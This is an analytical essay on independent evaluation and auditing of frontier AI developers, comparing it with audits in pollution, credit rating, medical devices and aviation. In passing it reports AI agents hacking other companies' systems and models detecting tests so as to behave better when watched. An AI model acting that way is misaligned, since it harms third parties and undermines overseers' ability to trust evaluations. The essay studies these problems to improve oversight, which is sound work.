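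The road map argument is serious because, if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it works against safety. But Anthropic both judges the danger and profits from the secrecy, and the same argument would justify withholding nearly any explanation of why models improve. A second expert reader, bound by the same confidentiality, could say whether METR's conclusions follow from the hidden evidence without giving it to competitors. A safety institute would be a natural choice if Anthropic agreed or the law gave the institute a right to see the material.

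Earlier redactions mattered much less. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the company's redactions justified on balance. In a similar review in March, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that none of them had removed anything that would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risks. The difference is more likely to come from evaluators' deeper access, which lets them find more that the company wants to protect, than from growing secrecy at Anthropic. The reviews covered different subjects, so they don't prove that the company has become more secretive.

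METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company harshly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its use of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. This is some evidence against the fear that companies simply shut out honest evaluators, though it comes from one company at a time of intense public pressure.

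When other arrangements fail, outsiders are less likely to find out. In a joint study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR let any company withdraw without public disclosure before approving the use of its private information. The companies had no right to approve the study as a whole, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a meaningful improvement on earlier terms. But a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers learning that it had taken part.

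Developers reasonably worry that evaluators may not keep their secrets safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds confidential data from several competing developers is an attractive target, and one with fewer than 50 staff has to defend itself against people who might otherwise attack the developers directly.

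### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from conversations with employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Both believe they were really dismissed for advocating safety. In an open letter, the three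 said they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their contact with outsiders with board members and senior executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

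Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, since a researcher could believe that disclosing information to METR was part of the job while the company believed that it broke the rules. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping personnel files private, but it has left its remaining staff to guess what they may disclose, and Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

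The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. The relationship did not visibly collapse: on 22 October METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from Redwood Research. But the publication date is weak evidence of what new work OpenAI would agree to.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a proposed remedy, which is that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's employees may tell the METR team what they would tell a colleague who works on the same risks, except for a short list of forbidden subjects. This rule looks better than a general policy on sensitive information because it protects both the company's secrets and employees who avoid the listed subjects.

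### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to trust an evaluator's report. Two evaluators could both report that a developer's safeguards are adequate, even if one spent four days sending prompts to a model and the other spent three months inside the company.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-3, they take even less on trust. At AAL-4, they can rule out material deception by the company, and their findings would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

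The levels describe confidence in an audit, not the safety of the company, so auditors working at AAL-4 could conclude with great certainty that a developer is reckless.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilots to make them so.

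METR's work at Anthropic since then looks closer to AAL-2, at least on the narrow question of research speed. METR used internal data, unreleased models and interviews, and it contradicted the company's public account. Because of the redactions, outsiders gained less confidence than METR did. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, but they want company boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full text. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious recipient, but it has no power to demand a copy.

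The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. As with patched cryptographic modules, this works only if somebody can repeat the affected checks quickly. The paper therefore recommends that software continuously monitor the parts that change fast, and that auditors return to check the slower ones, such as governance.

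### The evaluators' own standards

Evaluators have begun to write common rules without waiting for governments. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and lists questions that evaluators should answer publicly about those conditions and their conflicts of interest. It lets the public see how far short OpenAI's offer to SecureBio fell, though it did not get SecureBio its 20 days with Astra. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, another standard for evaluation methods.

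A disclosure standard is easier to agree on than a method, since an evaluator can follow it while testing however it likes. Testing methods are much less developed. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluations at Stanford, says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable with each step from a single model to a group of interacting agents. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that results often generalize poorly to other settings, though he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of very long-term goals. Evaluations can therefore support some conclusions, but competent evaluators could still disagree about which ones.

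In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked each developer to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as its own safety staff. The request for several groups is probably the most useful, because one group could catch another's mistakes and a developer would find it harder to pressure any of them. Anthropic's terms give METR nearly the access requested but not full editorial control, and no other evaluator has these terms.

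Nearly 30 countries support an international statement in favour of independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that an international framework can work before the United States has one of its own. He is probably right, because the main developers are American. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, hopes that mid-sized countries could instead combine their buying power with California's to persuade the companies.

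### Too few people who can do the work

The six METR employees at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of METR's full-time staff. Sending a team of that size to each of the six companies that promised under the White House's September accord to use outside auditors would take 36 people and leave few for other work. California's new registry of auditors will presumably add to the demand.

Higher pay solves part of the staffing problem. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those at the leading developers. But higher pay at one evaluator may only draw people away from another, or from a safety institute, unless more people learn to do the work. Evaluators also need experts in a wide range of subjects, which O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say include privacy, mental health, cyber security, bias and physical safety.

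The shortage also makes independence harder to achieve. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, points out that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. This would be a sensible precaution in a mature profession, but in a field of a few dozen organisations it would keep some of the best-qualified people out of work that no one else is available to do. For some years, it may have to be enough for evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest and step aside from particular cases.

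They also suggest that evaluators form consortia where no single organisation has all the necessary skills, and that the field set up an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist endorsements. A small specialist could then qualify for biological risks without having to show that it can test for hacking, much as UKAS accredits a laboratory for a defined scope. Accreditation would not train anyone, though, and a safety institute could help more with training by taking evaluators' staff on secondment.

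### Which tests should governments run themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American auditing systems, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. It divided an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government judges only the auditors, which is close to accreditation.

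They argue that the difference depends mainly on how critical the audit is. Public bodies do more where the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the company's claims are expensive to verify. Where an audit is less critical, efficiency matters more, and the work should go to whoever already has the staff, skills and access.

For AI, this led them to propose that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially "white-box" tests, in which the tester can examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which allow a partial view. Private evaluators could run "black-box" tests, in which the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs, and audit security and governance, all under public oversight. They roughly estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds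 of public employees to do the public share of this work. They acknowledge that their case studies describe how industries divide the work but don't measure whether the division is effective.

Events since 2024 support their reasoning about sensitivity. The redactions in November show that a deep examination of a developer turns up information the developer will not let the public see. Zero Energy also fits their scheme fairly well, because a public body ran a critical test and a private firm helped build it.

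But METR, a private non-profit, carried out the deepest published examination of a developer in 2026, work that Stein and colleagues would have expected a public body to lead. They counted public bodies among the most independent auditors, yet in June the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports. METR was free in November to publish a finding that embarrassed Anthropic days before its stock market debut. Still, METR is less independent in one respect than a public body with legal powers would be, because Anthropic could decline to invite it back.

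The sensitivity of information is a reason to restrict who reads it, but not by itself a reason for the reader to be a civil servant. The argument for public testers is stronger where the test depends on state secrets, such as how intelligence agencies attack networks, because a private evaluator may never be able to see them. Stein and colleagues also assumed that public bodies would have extensive access to models and premises, but the British and American institutes still have no legal right to that access.

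## What do other industries show about auditors paid by those they audit?

Some AI evaluators take fees from the developers they check, and nobody has shown whether this changes their findings. Finding out would require repeating the evaluators' tests and comparing the results, as economists have done for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The trial is probably the best evidence on this question from any industry.

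### How Gujarat's audits worked before the trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants that were likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court had foreseen that auditors might cheat. Each audit team needed people with degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed a false report. So Gujarat already had something like accreditation, along with auditor rotation and a threat of punishment.

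These safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants in the trial's comparison group paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

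### What the researchers changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
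| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-tests | Very little checking | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor did. Near the end of the second year they also made surprise visits to some plants under the old arrangement, which showed how honest the ordinary audits were.

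The ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, but in the re-tests 59% were. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the re-tests. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Accreditation judges the firm, so an accreditor could have found such a firm's staff and instruments adequate without learning which of its reports were reliable.

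The new arrangement did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported readings just under the limit for fine particles at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

Plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

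The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Making audits of AI developers more honest might therefore change little in a country where nobody can act on the findings.

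### Which of the changes mattered?

The trial cannot settle this, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. If a central pool pays a flat fee but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can pick a lenient one. Random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. Without re-tests, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

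Two results hint at the separate effects of the bonus and the re-tests. At plants under the new arrangement, reported pollution fell during the first year and then jumped at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise it, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old arrangement also became more accurate after a surprise re-test at one of their plants, so re-tests may work without the other changes.

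A common fund for AI evaluators would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat, so it may not achieve the same 80% reduction in false passes.

The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed fee.

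India's national government has copied less of it. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, and an official's findings override an auditor's if the two conflict. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. The rules forbid other financial ties between auditor and company but don't address the conflict that the fee itself creates.

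### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its competitor S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

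The average rise was about a fifth of one rating category, which is clear evidence of bias but far too small to explain what happened to mortgage securities in the 2000s. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 securities backed by home loans in 2006 and 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. By 2010 they had cut many of them from the top grade, AAA, to junk.

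Payment by issuers was one of several faults at the credit rating agencies. *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* (Panchuk, 2011) summarises the subcommittee's finding that the agencies depended on Wall Street firms for new business. A bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers" of the meltdown. At Moody's, it found pressure from the paying firms and a drive for market share, but also faulty computer models and too few resources. An agency with no conflict of interest could have used the same models and given many of the same grades.

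The law made matters worse by allowing some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold only assets with good ratings, so they needed the rating whether or not they believed it. A theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argues that this reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. A statute also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from overseeing the agencies' methods. Under a law that requires AI audits, developers could likewise need the certificate but have no interest in what the auditor finds.

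Making investors pay for credit ratings again would not have fully removed the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters also favour the investors who pay them, though less so when a company's investors are sophisticated. Issuers may also tell a rater more when they have a contract with it. Similarly, an AI evaluator paid by insurers could have a reason to exaggerate a danger if a bad report justified a higher premium.

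In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to study a system close to the Gujarat design, in which a separate body would assign raters to complex securities, and to adopt it unless the SEC found a better one (Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*). SEC staff published the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the SEC held a public discussion in May 2013, but issuers still choose their raters. One objection was that an issuer unhappy with its assigned rating could buy another. The Senate investigators suggested instead that the SEC rank the agencies by how accurate their ratings had proved (Insurance Journal, 2011).

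### PIP breast implants and the limits of checking procedures

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

European law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a national authority. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which certified its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they came. The auditors did not test finished implants or check the purchasing records, which could have revealed the cheaper material. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice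 ruled that the law had not required them to do either, or to arrive unannounced, unless they had signs that something was wrong.

PIP chose and paid its certifier, but the fee does not seem to be the main reason the certifier missed the fraud. A certifier assigned at random and paid by the state would probably have missed it too if it had arranged its visits in advance and read the same documents. Surprise visits and tests of finished implants would have been much more likely to catch the fraud, and European law now requires both.

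The AI certificate based on ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar gap. A developer could show its certifier an excellent procedure for testing models, then skip the procedure for a model it wanted to release quickly. The certifier would be more likely to notice if it picked a released model at random and asked for the raw test records.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and checkers on the company's staff

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let manufacturers' own engineers do part of its certification work, because it doesn't have enough staff to examine every component. Boeing employed and managed the engineers who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX.

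The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know this when they approved the aircraft. False sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee described several cases in which Boeing engineers who were supposed to act for the FAA had failed to alert it to possible safety problems.

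An engineer in that position depends on the manufacturer for a salary and a career, which is a closer tie than an outside auditor has to a client who pays a fee. In December 2020, Congress responded by giving the FAA a say in who holds these posts and setting penalties for managers who interfere with the engineers' work.

But independence alone would not have solved the other problem, which was that officials relied on outdated information about the software. An outside firm that had assessed the early version of MCAS and never heard about the change would have made the same mistake. This could easily happen in AI, where developers keep changing their models and safeguards. Delegation also left the FAA with less first-hand knowledge of the design, so it was less able to notice what Boeing's engineers had not told it.

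### Why boiler inspection worked better

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first TÜV, one of a family of German inspection organisations whose work now ranges from cars to medical devices. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1866.

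Boiler owners paid for these inspections, as plants did in Gujarat, but the boiler inspector was also the insurer. If it passed a cracked boiler to please the owner, it might have to pay for the explosion. In an association of owners, the other members would share that cost, so they had good reason to want strict inspections of one another's boilers.

Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but no one ran a trial of inspection, and better steel, engineering codes and safety laws must account for some of the decline. It is still plausible that inspectors are more careful when they insure what they inspect, and the PIP case fits that explanation. TÜV Rheinland also grew out of a boiler inspection association, but it certified PIP's quality system without insuring the implants. It risked lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it was wrong, but it had not promised in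 advance to compensate every patient.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

AI evaluators paid by developers face the same basic conflict of interest, and it may well be stronger. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served several hundred plants, so a firm that lost one client could find others. The United States has only about half a dozen leading AI developers, and a commercial evaluator that offended one of them might lose a large part of its income. Duflo and colleagues point out that a concentrated market can also help, because auditors' reputations matter more there. But they add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight. Credit rating was such a market, dominated by two agencies.

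Financial ties other than audit fees also matter. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, also earned millions from consulting for it before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Accenture has a similar conflict in its work for Anthropic. After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB to oversee company auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

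Random assignment would be harder in AI, because only two or three organisations might be able to test a model for biological dangers, and one of them might have a conflict of interest. A deep examination also takes time to set up, since the evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. In AI, a sensible term might be two or three years, after which a different evaluator would take over.

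Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimated would come to $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to rotate. The plan covers who chooses and pays the evaluators, but it does not include pay for accuracy or the regular re-tests that, in Gujarat, made it possible to tell honest reports from false ones.

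AI models can be re-tested, but this takes some preparation. A factory's chimney is still there ten days later, whereas a developer may have changed or replaced its model. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the version the evaluator tested, along with its safeguards and settings. The overseer would also need people able to repeat the test, and they are scarce.

Paying evaluators for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of fine particles per cubic metre and a standard way to measure them. Frontier AI has few comparable limits or measurements. *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* (Nonnecke, 2024) notes that even "bias" can mean more than 50 different things, so an auditor has to say which it checked. An AI evaluator can be lenient without inventing data, by trying less hard to break the safeguards or by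 calling a weakness "moderate". A re-test might find the weakness but could not easily prove that the first evaluator had been dishonest. Bonuses would therefore work much better for narrow tests with a clear result, such as whether a model can break into a particular practice network, than for overall judgements of a developer's safety.

The insurance that supported boiler inspection is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. A boiler explosion mostly damaged the owner's property and injured people nearby, and explosions happened often enough for insurers to price the risk. If criminals use a model to hack into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients are harmed, and the developer may lose nothing. One model could also cause losses in many countries at once and ruin its developer's insurer. Koivula and Tlaie therefore argue that insurance will encourage careful evaluation only if liability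 law makes clear who pays for such harm. Even then, a hospital would have to prove which model the attackers used and that they could not have broken in without it.

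## Who else could oversee the evaluators?

AI evaluators rarely lose money when they miss a problem, unlike boiler inspectors that also insured the boilers they inspected, so some other body has to catch careless evaluators. Americans have proposed four arrangements. The government could license private regulators that compete for developers' business. Developers could pay for a self-regulatory body under federal supervision. Congress could create a public board to inspect AI auditors, as it did for accountants. Or CAISI could test and clear models itself, which would leave no private evaluators to oversee.

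| | Licensed private regulators | Industry-funded body | Public board | CAISI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer | The government, which runs the licensing agency | Undecided, but the board would include independent experts | For accountants, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The administration |
| Who pays | Taxpayers pay the agency, and developers pay the private regulators | Mostly developers | For accountants, mainly the audited companies, through a compulsory levy | Taxpayers |
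| What it can do to a lax auditor | Suspend, restrict or revoke its licence | Not specified | Fine it, bar its staff or strike it off | Nothing, since CAISI does the testing |
| Who corrects the overseer's errors | Not specified | A federal agency, probably the SEC | For accountants, the SEC and then the courts | Not specified |

### Private regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their proposal "regulatory markets". They outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when OpenAI's leading language model was still GPT-2. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Officials don't know enough to write detailed technical rules for AI. Industry standards bodies know more, but voters have no control over them, and many of the choices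 involved are about values. Hadfield and Clark would therefore divide the work:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, once they show that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and can switch to another.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it.
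5. The government checks the results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke the private regulator's licence.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on strictness, because each would lose its licence if it failed to achieve the outcome set by the government. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to draw investors and engineers into inventing better tests.

They also expect the market to cross borders. In their example, some private regulators of facial recognition check a developer's training data, others run statistical tests on its software, and one convenes jury-like panels. Each country licenses the methods it trusts, and a developer picks a private regulator accepted in every country where the developer wants to sell. This could spare developers some repeat testing even if governments never agreed on a common standard.

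Fathom, the non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, promotes a milder version. In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), write the technical criteria for meeting the government's goals. Developers who opt in get a signal that customers trust and more certainty about their legal position, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

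Hadfield, who works with Fathom, does not think an opt-in system is enough for the worst dangers. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she supported a bill that would require verification of the most powerful models and have CAISI decide, with other agencies and outside experts, how much risk is acceptable.

### Freedman and Scholl on facts and incentives

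Freedman argued in Transformer that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. An IVO would find out what a model can do, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. The suspension of Fable 5 shows why this is attractive. If a licensed verifier had already reported how much Amazon's technique added to what attackers could do, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, but would have had to explain why it disagreed with the report.

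Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replied in July with *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which points out that good evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. He is right that even a sound finding can be politicized. But separating the finding from the decision would at least let the public see when officials had ignored the evidence, which was hardly possible in June.

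Scholl's more important objection is about incentives:

1. A developer chooses and pays its IVO.
2. Every licensed IVO meets the government's minimum, so a developer gains little by choosing a stricter one.
3. An IVO therefore wins clients by being fast and cheap, and loses them by doing more than the minimum.

The rating agencies behaved this way before 2008. Scholl adds that penalties tend to be late and small. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. An IVO also cannot rely on customers to demand rigour. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they could lose the building, but some of the harm from a badly tested model would fall on people who never bought it. Fathom has also dropped the private regulator's power to impose fines, so an IVO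 could punish a client only by cutting off its own income.

Hadfield and Clark had already accepted much of this. They want private regulators to compete on speed and cost, and rely on the government to stop them from falling below the minimum. They blame the rating agencies' failure on the absence of government oversight, and Boeing's on the underfunding of the aviation regulator. They also expect private regulators to report competitors that cheat. But they acknowledge that their model cannot work if a government lacks the will or money to police the market. In August, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) renewed the case for licensed IVOs after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other companies. It argued that verifiers should not be part of a developer or an industry-run body, but did not answer Scholl's point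 about who chooses the verifier.

The dispute is largely about whether a government can measure the outcome it demands. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes and revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients crash too often. It cannot count the biological attacks that good testing prevented, and it would be absurd to wait for an attack before concluding that a testing company was lax. In one of Hadfield and Clark's own examples, on biological weapons, a testing company would get a licence if its work justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not get useful help from a model, and a group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence. Those experts would be judging the company's methods rather than its results. They would need the same scarce skills as a safety institute's staff, and competition between testing companies would not reduce the need for their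 judgement.

The small number of frontier developers also weakens the proposal. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. But there are only about half a dozen leading American frontier developers, so the government would have roughly as many regulators to watch as companies. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market. If only two licensed verifiers could test for biological dangers, both would know that revoking one licence would leave a monopoly.

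Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing, but evaluators would still compete if the overseer assigned more work to those whose results had held up in re-tests. They would then be trying to satisfy the overseer instead of the developer. Like the bonuses in Gujarat, this would work best for narrow tests.

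Insurers could also oversee evaluators, since they would have to pay for harms that an evaluation missed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, on the same principle as boiler inspection. Insurance addresses Scholl's objection better than licensing does, but only for harms that courts can trace to a developer.

In a licensed market, the government would therefore still have to judge tests, though it would no longer have to invent them. The fee would still create a conflict of interest.

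### A self-regulator for the developers

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC.

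Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests starting with voluntary reviews. Developers would share a model up to 30 days before releasing it, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, working with federal agencies where national security was involved. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

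Most of the money would come from industry, which could pay for skilled staff and computing power without waiting for Congress. The proposal also had political appeal. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury secretary helped to develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a tougher system, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares to the FAA because it would give a federal agency the power, from its first day, to block a release.

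FINRA's record is not reassuring. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. After FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Kahn reports both criticisms. SLCG's clients may benefit if brokers look bad, but its analysis used public records that others can check.

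An AI version could easily be weaker than FINRA. American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees, and it has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do much damage by objecting to its bill. The AI body would begin with perhaps half a dozen voluntary members, each of which might supply a large share of its budget. In Kahn's piece, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern about the voluntary stage and called for a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards.

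The body Hassabis proposes would do much of the testing itself and, with the government, encourage outside auditors to help. He does not explain how it would discipline a careless auditor. If it also accredited those auditors, it would have the conflict of interest that ISO/IEC 17011 forbids.

### Could separate funding fix it?

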